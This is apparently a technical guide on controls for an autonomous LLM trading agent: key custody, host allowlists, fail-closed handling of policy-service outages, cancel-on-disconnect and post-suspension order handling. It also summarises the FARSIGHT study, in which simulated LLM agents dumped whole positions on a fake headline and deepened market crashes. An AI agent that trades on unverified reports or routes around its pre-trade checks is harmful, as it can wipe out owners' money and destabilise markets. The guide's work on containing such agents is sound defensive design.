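The policy service can't check orders that bypass it. A thief with the key could spend the whole $100,000 on a thinly traded share that he is selling himself, and the owner would first learn of it from the completed trade. If the owner waits for a suspicious order before suspending the agent, the money may already be gone.

The risk that an unlisted host could gain access to the broker depends on where the broker key is stored. If the key is on the agent's machine, any unlisted host the agent has reached may now have a copy. If only the pre-trade check program holds the key, contact with an unlisted host doesn't create a second route to the broker. The contact may still mean that the agent is following someone else's instructions, but its orders remain subject to every limit.

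Suppose a healthy agent contacts an unlisted host on 1 day in 20 because of software updates and similar traffic. Under the assumptions used for forbidden symbols, the chance of a fault after one such contact is about 2%. If the key is out of reach, this doesn't justify suspension, which is worth its cost only at a threshold of 5%. If a stolen key could cost $20,000 instead of the $1,000 assumed earlier, the threshold falls to 0.25%, and the owner should suspend the agent every time. That would cause about 13 needless suspensions a year, so it is better to move the key out of reach.

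The other premise is that an unknown host may well mean stolen credentials. NSE's *Enhancement of API Authentication & Security for Exchange Empanelled Vendors* (2024) says that several of the cyber-attacks reported to exchanges had exploited weaknesses in trading interfaces. That doesn't show how common such attacks are, or whether they involved stolen credentials. Harmless explanations are also common when customers share their logins. A banking source quoted by Gulf News said that banks can't automatically call an agent's activity unauthorised if the customer handed over the password.

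An owner can rule out most harmless explanations for a connection from a new host by using the agent's key only for the agent. An order from an unregistered machine then strongly suggests that someone has copied the key, even if the broker rejected the order.

If a thief is using the agent's broker key from a new host, suspending the agent isn't enough, because the thief's orders don't pass through the policy service. Someone also has to revoke the key at the broker. The owner needs a separate login for this, which must not depend on the key or on the agent's machine.

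Many owners can't monitor the broker's access log in real time, but the policy service can compare the broker's reports with its own record of approved orders. If the broker reports an order with no matching approval, the order bypassed the policy service, and the response should again be to suspend the agent and revoke the key. The comparison has to keep running while the agent is suspended. The owner's manual trades would also trigger this response, so the owner should make them in a different account.

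### Harmless changes that look like new hosts

When a broker switches to a backup data centre, its numeric address usually changes but its name doesn't. Listing hosts by name rather than numeric address therefore avoids a false stop. The connecting program must still check the server's certificate, with which an outside authority confirms that the server controls that name. If the certificate doesn't match the broker's name, the program should refuse the connection and suspend the agent, because a false server could collect the key or report trades that never happened.

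Some professional connections use numeric addresses, which the exchange can announce in advance. NSE has published a range of 128 gateway addresses for members that connect directly, so a member can list the whole range before a switch happens.

The owner should prepare for certificate changes in the same way. In 2024, NSE reminded members that its certificates lasted one year and that the old ones would expire in June or July, depending on the market. A system that accepts only one certificate would stop when that certificate expires. The owner can avoid this by storing both the old and new certificates with the dates on which each is valid. A person should confirm every change on the broker's or exchange's own site, since an attacker could send a false announcement. The agent shouldn't be able to edit the list.

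When a cloud service replaces a failed machine, the new machine may have a new address. The list of trusted addresses in Interactive Brokers' desktop software accepts single addresses but not ranges. Interactive Brokers' *Remote TWS API Connections with Trader Workstation* gives the example of a cluster that may connect from any of 32 addresses, all of which the customer has to enter. Entering them all prevents false stops, but it also admits every other machine in the cluster, including any used for tests.

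A tidier solution is to send all orders through one fixed address and tell the machines apart by their certificates. The replacement machine gets its own certificate after the build check, and the owner revokes the old one. Trading can resume without a suspension once the old machine's one-minute permission expires.

In India, the owner has to plan for replacing a host, because the exchange allows only one change of IP address per calendar week. SAMCO, a broker, requires seven full days between changes, so an owner who changes the address on a Friday can't change it again on Monday. At Upstox, a change also cancels existing access tokens, so someone has to log in again (*Static IP Management APIs*, 2026). Zerodha told developers on its forum that it would allow a primary and a secondary address for each application. Registering the backup machine's address as the secondary one avoids a wait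 of several days.

Redirects come mostly from suppliers of news and data. A supplier may store its files with a content network, a company that delivers other firms' files from servers around the world. If the supplier uses its own name for those servers, the agent connects to no new host name. If the supplier redirects the agent to the content network's name, the proxy refuses the connection and the agent misses an article. The owner can then permit the exact name the supplier uses. Permitting the whole network would also admit its other customers, who could include an attacker.

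A redirect in response to an order is more serious because following it could send the broker key to another machine. The program that sends orders should never follow redirects, and receiving one should suspend the agent until a person has asked the broker about it.

Software updates often connect the agent's machine to new servers too. A library may check for a new version or send usage statistics to its maker without any decision by the language model. The owner should turn off automatic updates and install new versions through the same hash and approval process as any other build. If an update has already changed the files on a running machine, the agent is an unapproved build, and the policy service should suspend it.

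For update servers, usage statistics and similar traffic, blocking the connection is enough. The owner can collect these destinations during paper trading and put them on a second list, and the proxy then blocks and logs connections to them without suspending the agent. If a healthy agent then contacts a host on neither list on only 1 day in 100, the chance that one such contact indicates a fault rises to about 9%. This is above the 5% threshold even with the key out of reach, so in the example account the agent is suspended as soon as it contacts a host on neither list. This rule causes two or three needless suspensions a year.

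## Outages of the policy service

Most of the limits set so far depend on a response from the policy service. Sooner or later the pre-trade check will query the service about whether an order is allowed and get no usable response, so the owner has to decide in advance what happens to the order in that case.

A program waiting for a reply can't distinguish a crashed server from a cut cable, so the owner has to define an outage by what reaches the pre-trade check.

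| What reaches the pre-trade check | A possible cause |
|---|---|
| No reply | The service has crashed, or the network is down |
| A late reply | Too many requests, or a slow database |
| An error or an unreadable reply | A faulty update, or a missing field |
| A reply based on an outdated policy | A lost update, or a restored backup |
| Two replies that disagree | Two copies of the service with different limits or totals |

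The check needs a deadline after which a reply from the policy service counts as late. The example agent can send only one order every ten seconds, so a two-second deadline would not slow it down. The check should discard late replies, because a late acceptance may be based on an old price. Each reply also needs to include the number of the order it refers to, or the check could apply a late acceptance to the next order.

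An outdated policy is the hardest of these failures to notice because the service still answers promptly. If each reply includes the policy's version number, the pre-trade check can reject any reply with a number lower than the highest it has received. This catches an old policy restored from a backup, but not a lost update, which leaves the number unchanged. To catch a lost update, the tool the owner uses to change the policy can read the version number back from the pre-trade check and warn the owner if the new version hasn't arrived.

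An old copy of the allowlist is harmless until the owner removes a share from the current list. A Google network had a similar problem in July 2025, when engineers unplugged the wrong network switch in a data centre, according to the company's account in Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025). The network lost its control system and, as designed, kept running on the last map it had. It began losing data when its layout changed and the map went out of date.

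### Why silence can't count as permission

Suppose the policy service crashes at 11:00. A minute later the agent, having misread a headline, sends an order to buy $20,000 of one company's shares.

| Time | Fail closed | Fail open |
|---|---|---|
| 11:01:00 | The check asks the service about the order | The check asks the service about the order |
| 11:01:02 | No reply, so the check refuses the order and logs the reason | No reply, so the check sends the order to the broker |
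| 11:01:03 | The agent receives the refusal | The order fills |
| 11:20:00 | The service returns and the account is unchanged | The service returns and the account holds $20,000 of a share capped at $12,000 |

Failing open also undermines the comparison of the broker's reports with the policy service's approvals, which is meant to reveal a stolen key. Orders let through during an outage have no approval, so each looks as if it were placed with a stolen key. The owner would have to ignore these alarms after an outage, when they may matter most. Anyone who can crash the service can also switch off its limits.

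*PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a filter that looks for confidential data in what programmers send to AI coding tools. It blocks the text if its classifier takes more than ten seconds, returns something unreadable, reports an error or gives an unknown verdict. It blocks in these cases because a false alarm only inconveniences the programmer, while a leak, like a filled order, is irreversible.

Failing closed can still stop an agent more often than necessary. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) tested agents whose rules no longer fit in the space available for them in the model's input. In all 48 overload cases, a design that sent as many rules as would fit ran the model with some rules missing. Adding a check before each run that every rule fit stopped the agent in all 48. In 23 of those cases, the agent stopped only because the design included rules that weren't in force. A version that sent only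 the rules in force stopped in the other 25.

### A permission that expires

The simplest rule is to refuse any order if the policy service doesn't respond. This would suit an agent that sends 20 orders a day, but it rejects every order sent during even a brief outage. A short-lived permission lets the check rely on the service's last explicit answer for a fixed time, so trading can continue through brief outages without treating a missing response as approval.

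1. The pre-trade check asks the policy service for a permission and notes the time.
2. The service confirms that the agent isn't suspended. It returns a signed permission containing the policy version, the limits, the running totals and a lifetime of 30 seconds.
3. The check verifies the signature and counts the 30 seconds from the moment it asked.
4. Ten seconds later the check asks for a renewal. Each success starts a new period of 30 seconds.
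5. When an order arrives, the check first tests whether the permission has expired. If it is valid but the service doesn't answer about this order, the check applies the limits and totals in the permission, adding any orders it has accepted since.
6. If no renewal succeeds, the permission expires. The check then refuses every new order, and the agent stays suspended until a person restarts it.

If the check counted the 30-second lifetime from the reply's arrival, it would accept a reply delayed in the network for a minute as valid for another 30 seconds, even though the information was already old. The lifetime is a duration rather than an expiry time, so the clocks on the two machines don't need to agree.

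If the policy service doesn't reply, replies late or returns an error, the agent's current permission remains valid until it expires. If the service returns an outdated policy or two conflicting replies, the permission should end at once, because its limits may be wrong.

When the service returns, its totals may lack orders that filled during the outage, so the person who restarts the agent should first compare them with the broker's records. The check must therefore keep answering requests for positions, accepting cancellations and responding to the restart command even when it has no valid permission. A rule can easily block one of these by accident. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a system that turns written policies into automatic checks on what agents do. One rule the system produced for a shop blocked customer lookups until the agent had authenticated the customer, which it could do only by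 looking the customer up. The same deadlock appeared in 4 of 53 candidate rules for retail.

### How much the agent can buy in 30 seconds

During the grace period, the agent may be trading under rules that the owner has just changed. The most it can buy is

order rate × order cap × duration = (1 order / 10 seconds) × $4,000 × 30 seconds = $12,000

This equals the example account's cap for one symbol, which the owner set to withstand a 20% overnight fall.

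The bound covers the worst case, in which the service would have refused all three purchases, for example because the owner had suspended the agent or removed the share from the allowlist just as the connection failed. The $12,000 is in addition to what the account already holds, so a position already at its cap could reach $24,000 if the totals in the permission were wrong. With correct totals, the check would refuse the purchases by itself.

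The order cap and the rate cap must both run inside the pre-trade check, because the formula fails if either depends on the service that is down. Without the rate cap, an agent sending ten orders a second could send 300 in the grace period. Those orders could total $1.2 million, so only the account's cash would limit the agent's spending. The check must also refuse an order that arrives exactly at 30 seconds. Otherwise, orders at 0, 10, 20 and 30 seconds would result in four purchases totaling $16,000.

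The bound does not cover sales, because the order cap exempts sales of shares the account already holds. Three sales of full positions would total $36,000.

A five-minute grace period would let the agent make $120,000 of purchases, more than the whole account. An owner with an unreliable connection could allow a full minute and keep the same $12,000 maximum by lowering the order cap to $2,000 until the service returns, though some of the agent's usual orders would then slightly exceed the cap.

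### What failing closed costs

US exchanges are open for 6.5 hours on about 252 days a year, or 1,638 hours. If the policy service is available for a fraction A of that time, failing closed stops the agent for 1,638 × (1 − A) hours:

- At 99.9% availability, the agent stops for about 1.6 hours a year and misses about 5 orders.
- At 99.5%, it stops for about 8.2 hours and misses about 25 orders out of roughly 5,000.

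If the agent makes $30 a day, for example, the missed trading costs about $8 a year in the first case and $38 in the second. The grace period reduces both amounts slightly.

The number of outages matters more than their total length, because a person has to restart the agent after each one that outlasts the grace period. The 8.2 hours could be one long outage or 49 outages of ten minutes each. At the $50 assumed earlier for a needless suspension, 49 outages cost $2,450. If the owner takes an hour to restart the agent each time, the agent is stopped for about 57 hours in total.

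A supplier's uptime promise may also cover hours when the market is closed. If a cloud company promises 99.9% uptime over the 8,760 hours of a year, its service can be down for about 8.8 hours without breaking that promise, and all of them could fall while the market is open.

For a small account, the cheapest improvement is to run the policy service on the same machine as the pre-trade check, so that a network failure cannot cut the connection between them. If that machine fails, the agent loses both its limits and its only route to the broker, so it cannot send unchecked orders.

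### Google's case for failing open

Google, which has far more experience of outages than any private trader, has chosen to make some of its policy checks fail open. On 12 June 2025, Service Control failed in every region of Google Cloud. This component checks that each request from a customer's software is authorised and within policy and quota. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's incident report in full, and Willison (2025) quoted matching passages two days after the failure.

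Google added code for extra quota checks to Service Control on 29 May. No request ran that code until 12 June, when a new policy arrived with blank fields. Google's systems copied the policy around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed wherever it read the policy. Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished switching off the faulty code within 40, but one large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover.

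The outage began at about 1:45 p.m. New York time on a Thursday. A trading agent whose policy service depended on the region slowest to recover would have lost the remaining 2 hours and 15 minutes of the session. That is more downtime than 99.9% availability allows in a year of trading hours.

Google promised to split Service Control into isolated parts that fail open, so that it can still serve requests when a check fails. This makes sense for quotas. If a quota check lets everything through for an hour, some customers exceed their computing allowance, which Google can probably absorb, whereas blocking everything stops many businesses at once. Google didn't specify which checks will fail open, and the promise may not cover the check that identifies who is making a request.

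Google responded differently to a later failure, in February 2026, when a faulty setting overloaded the safety filter for its Gemini models and customers got errors for almost two hours. Google Cloud (2026) listed stricter checks on new settings and better alerts as remedies, but did not list letting requests through without the filter.

A purchase of shares is closer to the safety filter than to the quota. If the policy service is down for the same 2 hours and 15 minutes, failing closed costs the example account about $10 in missed trading, at $30 a day. This excludes the repair, which the owner has to make either way. Failing open would let a faulty agent put the whole $100,000 into one share, and a 20% fall would then cost $20,000. Failing closed is therefore cheaper if the chance of a fault is above about 1 in 1,900. At the illustrative rate of 1 in 500 used for forbidden symbols, the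 expected loss from failing open is $40, compared with $10 for failing closed. The margin isn't huge, but it grows if whatever crashed the service also disturbed the agent, or if an attacker crashed it on purpose.

The answer can change when the blocked order is a hedge, a trade that reduces the risk of an existing position. Another account might hold $100,000 in shares and an offsetting position that the agent must keep adjusting. If the agent can't restore the hedge all afternoon and the shares have a daily standard deviation of 1%, a typical gain or loss over those hours is about $590. The owner is left with a risk that the hedge was meant to remove, instead of the cash that a blocked purchase would leave.

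*AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes that when the authorisation service fails, the check on a robot controlled by a language model should refuse ordinary actions but still permit a small set of emergency actions approved in advance. These include stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and asking a person for help. A separate, narrow policy governs them, and a crash of the authorisation program must never let the model's raw command through.

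The owner of a hedged account could approve hedging trades in advance, limited to one named instrument, one direction, and the size that offsets the current position. This resembles reduce-only trading, except that a hedge may open a new position to offset an old one. The pre-trade check would need recent position data to enforce the size limit, because a hedge larger than the position is a new bet. The example account has no hedge to maintain, so its check can refuse every new order once the permission expires.

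### Retries, a second instance and local limits

Retrying a request to the policy service is harmless if the repeat has the same order number, because the service then won't count the same $2,000 twice. Resending the order itself to the broker is riskier, because the first copy may already have filled. Nasdaq designed its order-entry protocol so that a client can resend messages after a lost connection without creating duplicates. If the broker doesn't guarantee this, the program has to look up the order before resending it, and it needs a record of the order to do that. Steward, the paper-trading system with the 3% breaker, records each order before submitting it, so that a crash can't leave an untracked fill.

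An order refused during an outage shouldn't be queued until the service returns. By then the price has changed, and several old orders could go out together. The agent should make the decision again and submit a new order. *NOMOS* applied a stricter rule to a flight booking. A customer confirmed the booking, the first attempt failed because of a formatting error, and the agent silently tried again. The check blocked the second attempt because the confirmation had covered only the first. This inconvenienced a customer who still wanted the flight, but a check that allows unlimited retries can't stop the agent from departing from what the person approved. For trades, repeating an identical request to the policy service within a few seconds seems safe enough, but anything later or different should count as a new order.

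Retries can also prolong an outage. When Service Control restarted in Google's largest regions, its many copies all sent requests to the same database at once and overloaded it. Google had left out the usual remedy, which is to wait longer after each failure and add a random delay so that programs don't all retry at the same time. An owner who runs fifty agents could cause a similar rush, though a single agent can't.

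A second instance of the policy service can take over when the first fails. If each is available 99.5% of the time and their failures are unrelated, both are down for only about 2.5 minutes of the trading year. But failures are often related, and if a tenth of each instance's downtime overlaps with the other's, both are down for about 50 minutes.

The June 2025 outage hit every region because all of them received the same faulty policy. In October 2026, a Google data centre near London lost power when a cable outside it failed. Google Cloud reported that the main and standby controllers ran the same logic and read the same sensors, and that neither started the generators. Batteries lasted a few minutes, and the disruption lasted more than six hours. It ended before US markets opened, but a London trader would have lost most of the day. Two instances of a policy service therefore need separate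 suppliers, and a policy change should reach the second instance only after it has worked on the first for a while.

The two instances also need a shared count of exposure and turnover. If each keeps its own, the agent could trade up to $100,000 through each. It is easier to let only one instance answer at a time. If both answer and disagree, the order should be refused and the agent suspended. Requiring both to approve every order would be a poor use of the second instance, because an outage of either would stop trading, for about 16 hours a year if each is available 99.5% of the time.

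Local limits protect against wrong values from the policy service. The pre-trade check keeps its own copy of the most important limits and applies either its own value or the service's, whichever is stricter. If a typing error raises the order cap in the policy service to $40,000, the local cap of $4,000 still applies. If the service lowers the cap to $1,000, the lower cap applies immediately. A symbol can be traded only if it appears in both copies of the allowlist.

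The check should treat a missing limit as zero. Blank fields crashed Google's service, but a program that accepted them might have treated a blank limit as no limit. Raising a limit requires changing it in both the service and the local copy, which is a small inconvenience for something the owner should do rarely and deliberately.

The alarm has to run independently of the service it monitors. In June 2025, Google took about an hour to post its first notice because the outage had also disabled its status page. Some customers got no warning from their own monitoring because it also ran on Google Cloud.

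### When the agent's own side is dead

If the machine that runs the pre-trade check loses power, no new orders leave it. Orders already in the market can still fill until someone cancels them, and only someone at the other end of the broken connection, such as the broker or exchange, can do that.

Many exchanges offer cancel-on-disconnect, which cancels a customer's working orders when the connection drops. The exchange and the customer's system send each other heartbeats, short messages that show the connection is working. CME Group's *Cancel on Disconnect* describes how this works at the largest US futures exchanges. If the customer's system is silent for one heartbeat interval, CME sends it a test message. If CME receives nothing by the end of the next interval, it closes the connection and cancels the orders.

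The shortest interval at Cboe's futures exchange is 5 seconds, so cancellation can start about 10 seconds after the last message, according to Cboe's *Automatic Cancel on Disconnect or Malfunction*. TMX's *Cancel on Disconnect* describes the three levels of sensitivity that the Toronto exchanges offer. IEX (2018), a US stock exchange, lets members choose whether cancellation includes orders for its opening and closing auctions.

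Crypto exchanges use a countdown timer that the customer's program starts and keeps resetting. If the resets stop, the exchange cancels the customer's orders. Kraken's *cancel_all_orders_after* recommends a 60-second countdown with a reset every 15 to 30 seconds, and the example in BitMEX's *Cancel All Of Your Order(s) After a Specified Timeout* is nearly the same. Kraken's *Your agent can trade now* offers the timer as a safety net for autonomous agents.

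| Exchange | What triggers cancellation | Orders that can survive |
|---|---|---|
| CME Group | Two silent intervals, or a dropped connection with no backup | Orders good until cancelled or until a set date |
| Cboe (futures) | Two silent intervals | The same, unless the customer's setting includes them |
| TMX | Two silent intervals; at higher levels, also a dropped connection or a normal logout | The same, plus orders for the close |
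| IEX | A lost connection | Auction orders, by choice or once locked in |
| Kraken | No reset before the countdown ends | None |

CME switches the service on for new connections, but the FIA argues that it should remain optional because cancelling orders after a disconnection can add to a firm's risk as well as reduce it. A working order may be half of a hedge, or a stop order that protects a position. In *Behavior on Abnormal Disconnect*, a forum discussion about FIX, a contributor lists stop-loss orders and orders for the close among those a trader probably wants to keep. FIX, a common messaging standard in trading, lets a trader mark individual orders for cancellation if the connection fails.

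Steward places a good-till-cancelled stop order as soon as a purchase fills. Feng and colleagues list these stops as the protection that remains if the language model reviewing Steward's positions fails. Kraken's timer, if it expired, would cancel every order in the account, including stops.

These services also miss some failures. At CME, a program that detects its own error and logs out normally doesn't trigger cancellation, so its orders stay in the market. TMX's highest level covers this case. Heartbeats show only that the connection works, and the software that maintains the connection may keep sending them after the agent freezes. CME can't cancel orders during part of the period before the market opens, and neither CME nor IEX guarantees that cancellation will succeed. TMX blocks new orders after a disconnection but lifts the block automatically soon afterwards, so its service isn't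 a suspension. Kraken's timer switches itself off after cancelling the orders, so an agent that restarts without setting it again has no protection.

A timer can cover outages of the policy service as well as dead machines if the pre-trade check resets it only while the check holds a valid permission from the service. If a permission lasts 30 seconds and the timer runs for 60, the exchange cancels the orders no more than 90 seconds after the check requested the last permission it received, even if the check reset the timer just before that permission expired. If the agent reset the timer itself, the orders could stay in the market throughout the outage.

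The owner of the example account probably can't use any of this directly. Cancel-on-disconnect monitors the broker's connection to the exchange, which stays up when the customer's machine fails. According to the FIA's futures guide, brokers typically don't pass a customer's disconnection on to the exchange, and the customer has to ask the broker to cancel the orders manually.

The danger is limited here because the $12,000 cap on each holding includes open buy orders. The owner can reduce the risk further by having the agent use only orders that expire at the close. A small watchdog program on another machine could also cancel the orders when the pre-trade check stops responding. Its key needs permission to cancel orders but not to place them. BitMEX allows this separation because a key with permission to cancel orders can run the timer, according to *dead mans switch enabled for api keys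 with order cancel permissions*. The last resort is a telephone on a different network, with the broker's number and account details written down beside it.

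## What happens to orders and positions after a suspension

When a stop condition suspends the example agent, the account may hold close to $100,000 of shares and have several orders waiting in the market. The owner has four options, listed from the smallest change to the account to the largest: block new orders, cancel the waiting orders, allow only orders that shrink a position, or sell everything.

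### Blocking new orders and cancelling working ones

Every suspension blocks new orders. This does little harm to an account that buys and holds shares, because it only misses some trades, but it can do serious harm partway through a trade that needs two orders. For example, an agent might buy $10,000 of one oil company's shares and plan to sell short $10,000 of a rival's, so that gains and losses from changes in the oil price roughly cancel out. If the suspension comes between the two orders, the account is left exposed to those changes.

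Buy orders already waiting below the market price can still fill after new orders are blocked, so a suspended account can go on buying throughout a crash. Cancelling the waiting orders prevents this, as long as the block comes first so that the agent can't replace them. Cancellations should also be exempt from the cap of one order every ten seconds, because cancelling twelve orders at that rate would take almost two minutes. The FIA guide says that a limit on message rates should never reject a cancellation.

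Cancelling all open orders can remove the account's protection against losses. Suppose the account holds 60 shares bought at $200, with a stop order to sell them if the price falls to $180. If the price slides to $150 during the suspension, the stop order limits the loss to about $1,200, compared with $3,000 without it. However, a stop order left in place needs watching. If the owner sells the 60 shares by hand and forgets to cancel the stop order, a later fall could trigger a sale of shares the account no longer holds.

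For the example account, the best default is to cancel unfilled buy orders and leave sell orders in place. Some professional software can already do this. CQG's *Emergency Controls* describes a page that cancels unfilled orders by account, symbol, algorithm or side (buy or sell). CQG built the page to meet rules that began in the EU and remain in UK law, where *Resilience of Trading Systems* requires an investment firm to be able to cancel any or all of its unfilled orders immediately. The firm must also know which algorithm sent each order. A private owner's agent likewise needs to label its orders as its own if the owner or another agent trades in the same account.

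Paired trades need one more label to link the two orders. If neither has filled, the policy service can cancel both. If one has filled, cancelling the other would leave the filled position unhedged, so the service should keep the unfilled order active and alert a person.

If the agent's machine fails, the owner can cancel orders in the broker's app. The FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires a trading venue to be able to cancel a member firm's orders if the firm asks and technical problems prevent the firm from cancelling them itself.

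### Reduce-only trading and selling everything

In reduce-only mode, the example account accepts only sales of shares it already holds. This lets a person wind down some positions after a suspension without the risk of enlarging them by mistake.

Reduce-only access is much less useful as a restriction on the agent. An agent that has read a false report of fraud could sell the whole $100,000 at poor prices without breaking the rule. An agent that can still sell isn't suspended in the sense used here, so the example account gives reduce-only access to the owner's login and none to the agent. Reduce-only access for the agent makes more sense when the agent is working properly and the owner only wants it to take less risk.

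Selling everything is justified when waiting could lead to a larger loss than the account can absorb. An account with heavy borrowing or short positions can lose more than its owner put in, and nobody may be available to step in for hours. The example account has neither problem. Selling its $100,000 of shares and buying them back would cost about $200 at 10 basis points each way, while holding them for another day would typically bring a gain or loss of around $800.

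Selling into a thin market costs far more. If a share trades only $100,000 a day, a $12,000 position is 12% of a day's trading, and selling it all at once could push the price down several per cent.

### How the FARSIGHT simulation worked

A sale can do more damage when many agents sell together. Wang and Saxena tested this as part of FARSIGHT, their framework for rating the robustness and security of trading agents. They measured how three language models trade, then put hundreds of simulated agents that traded the same way into one market.

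The models were OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-flash and Google's gemini-3.5-flash. Each received 108 descriptions of a market, covering every combination of

- nine price changes over the past five minutes, from −6% to +6%,
- either no headline or an unsourced report that US regulators were investigating the company's accounts,
- a position of 300 shares, either just bought or showing a 3% loss, and
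- three large US shares.

The models received each description three times and replied with an order to buy, sell or hold. DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time they received the headline, and Luna sold 77% of the time. When they sold, they nearly always sold the whole position.

The models differed more when there was no headline. Luna never traded. After a 6% fall, DeepSeek sold a losing position in 89% of cases. Gemini often bought more after a fall if it had just opened the position, but sometimes sold if the position was losing money.

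The researchers also tested the models on real hoaxes. All three sold everything when shown a version of the fake press release that sank the shares of Emulex, a technology company, in 2000. Gemini sold in 96% of cases when shown a 2013 tweet from a hacked news account about explosions at the White House, but in only 28% when the tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did. Gemini seems to have remembered the hoax, which wouldn't help it recognize a new one.

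The simulated market had one share with a fixed true value of $100 and ran for an hour in one-second steps. Each second, the price moved by

price change = λ × (shares bought − shares sold) + random noise

where λ is the effect of one share on the price. It started at $0.0004 and could rise fivefold when prices became volatile. Ordinary investors bought 80 shares a second for every dollar the price was below $100.

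Each agent held 300 shares and decided once every four minutes, the delay the researchers had measured in TradingAgents, a popular open-source design. The agents' clocks were staggered. Ten minutes into the hour, one of three shocks arrived:

- **Fake headline.** The report of an investigation reached 14 in 15 agents. Without agents, it lowered the price by 0.1%.
- **Sell program.** An outside seller sold 120,000 shares over ten minutes, or 200 a second. Ordinary investors absorb that many when the price is $2.50 too low, which is close to the 2.6% fall in the simulation.
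- **Outside crash.** A seller sold 220,000 shares in five minutes, which lowered the price by 9.2%, much as in the US flash crash of 2010.

### What the agents and the controls did

The researchers then added controls that worked without the language model. A freeze blocked the agents' new orders for ten minutes if the price fell in one minute by more than three times its normal one-minute standard deviation. Hard limits capped each position at 300 shares and stopped an agent from trading once it had lost 3% of a full position. A third control let agents act on a headline only if another source confirmed it.

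The table gives the average of the deepest falls below $100 over 50 runs, with 400 agents that traded as DeepSeek did.

| Setting | Fake headline | Sell program | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Second source for headlines | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |

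The headline caused a crash because the agents sold so quickly. The 400 agents together held 120,000 shares, as many as the sell program, but offered most of them within about four minutes instead of ten. With hard limits alone, the price still fell by at least 5% in 6% of the headline runs, because the agents sold before they had lost anything. Checking for a second source had no effect in the other two shocks, where the agents were reacting to prices.

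Gemini's agents deepened the outside crash only to 10.8%, and Luna's had no effect on it. When DeepSeek's agents decided every minute instead of every four, the crash deepened to 35.9% without controls.

The freeze sometimes stopped trading when nothing was wrong, because the agents' own orders moved the price. In an hour without a shock, it stopped the 400 DeepSeek agents 0.6 times on average, or about four times in a US trading day. It stopped Gemini's agents 2.4 times an hour. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations reduced these rates to 0.2 and 1.5. With the higher threshold and the hard limits together, every fall was still within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

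### Halting compared with selling

The hard limits in the table halt an agent and leave its shares in the account. Wang and Saxena also tried a stop-loss that sold the position at the same 3% loss. Across the three models and three shocks, this made the price fall by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first sales lowered the price enough to push other agents past a 3% loss, and their sales did the same to the next group. The freeze didn't prevent this, because the stop-loss orders bypassed it. With the freeze on, the outside crash became a collapse in all 150 runs.

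A halt could trap investors in a share whose true value has fallen. The researchers tested this by lowering the true value by 8%. Without controls, the agents' selling pushed the price 9.6% to 11.1% below the new value, and their investors ended 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind those who held. With the freeze and hard limits, the price ended within 0.1% of the new value.

However, the market's design favours holding. Its ordinary investors always know what the share is worth and buy whenever it is cheap, so the price recovers. In a real market, buyers may disappear for days, and a company may keep getting worse after the first bad news. The test with true news involved a single drop to a new value, which is easier on someone who holds than a long decline.

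The researchers tested 15 variations of the simulation, including weaker and stronger buying by ordinary investors, different position sizes, a mix of the three models, and five kinds of investor. In every variation, the 400 agents deepened the outside crash by at least 3.5 percentage points, and the freeze and hard limits together kept the fall within 1.1 points of the level without agents. They also had Luna make live decisions after the headline instead of drawing on its earlier answers. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with either method.

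Changing the agents' timing had the largest effect on the main crash result. When each agent had its own cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of runs, but 600 crashed it in 97%. Real agents are unlikely to share a schedule, so this version is probably more realistic.

The market was also thin, since selling about $12 million over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6%. Crashing a deeper market took proportionally more agents. At five times the depth, 1,500 agents reacting to the headline caused a crash in every run. That is about 1% of the agentic accounts Robinhood had reported by September 2026, but they would all have to hold the same stock and react in the same way.

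The stop-loss result is less certain than the result for the freeze and hard limits. Every agent sold at the same 3% loss. Real owners buy at different prices and choose different limits, which would spread out their sales. The table of robustness checks doesn't cover stop-loss selling, so it doesn't show how many of the 400 collapses would remain with varied prices and limits.

### Does this apply to one small account?

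The example account is too small to start a cascade, since selling $12,000 of a share that trades $500 million a day adds about 0.002% to the day's volume. If thousands of other accounts are about to sell on the same signal, one owner can't prevent the crash by holding, and might save money by selling before the others. The cascade argument against automatic selling is therefore strongest for brokers, whose default settings can apply to thousands of accounts at once.

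A single owner has other reasons to halt without selling. The trigger may be a fault in the agent or a wrong price, and neither is evidence of what the shares are worth. The example account has no borrowed money, and its positions were within their caps when the agent bought them, so waiting an hour to sell will usually cost the owner little.

The models' tendency to sell everything on one headline matters even for a small account. The order-size cap exempts sales, so the example agent could sell a full $12,000 position in one order near the bottom of a crash. The daily loss limit of $2,400 might not stop it in time, because a 17.3% fall in a full position would lose $2,076 if nothing else had moved. FARSIGHT's hard limit applies to each position, so it would have halted trading after a $360 loss.

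An owner could get similar protection by freezing the agent's orders in any share that drops sharply within a minute. A threshold of three standard deviations would cause many false freezes. If price changes follow a normal distribution, each share has a 0.135% chance of such a fall in any minute, which works out to about one fall every two trading days. An account with nine holdings would have around five freezes a day. Five standard deviations is a better starting point, although false freezes will still happen because real price changes have fatter tails. The freeze can end automatically after ten minutes because a sharp drop in price doesn't imply that the agent is faulty. The owner can still sell during that time with a separate login.

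### The response to each stop condition

In the example account, no stop condition triggers an automatic sale. The conditions differ mainly in how the policy service or the owner treats working orders.

| Stop condition | Working orders | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Order in a forbidden symbol, rejected | Cancel purchases, leave sales | Keep |
| Daily loss limit reached, or an attempt to exceed the turnover cap | Cancel purchases, leave sales | Keep; the owner may sell by hand |
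| Oversized purchase reached the market | Cancel purchases, including any unfilled part of that order | The owner sells any amount above the $12,000 cap |
| Agent contacted an unknown host | Cancel purchases, leave sales | Keep |
| Unknown host used the broker key | Revoke the key, cancel everything, then replace protective stops by hand | The owner reviews every position |
| Policy service lost | Cancel purchases, leave sales | Keep until someone has checked the totals |

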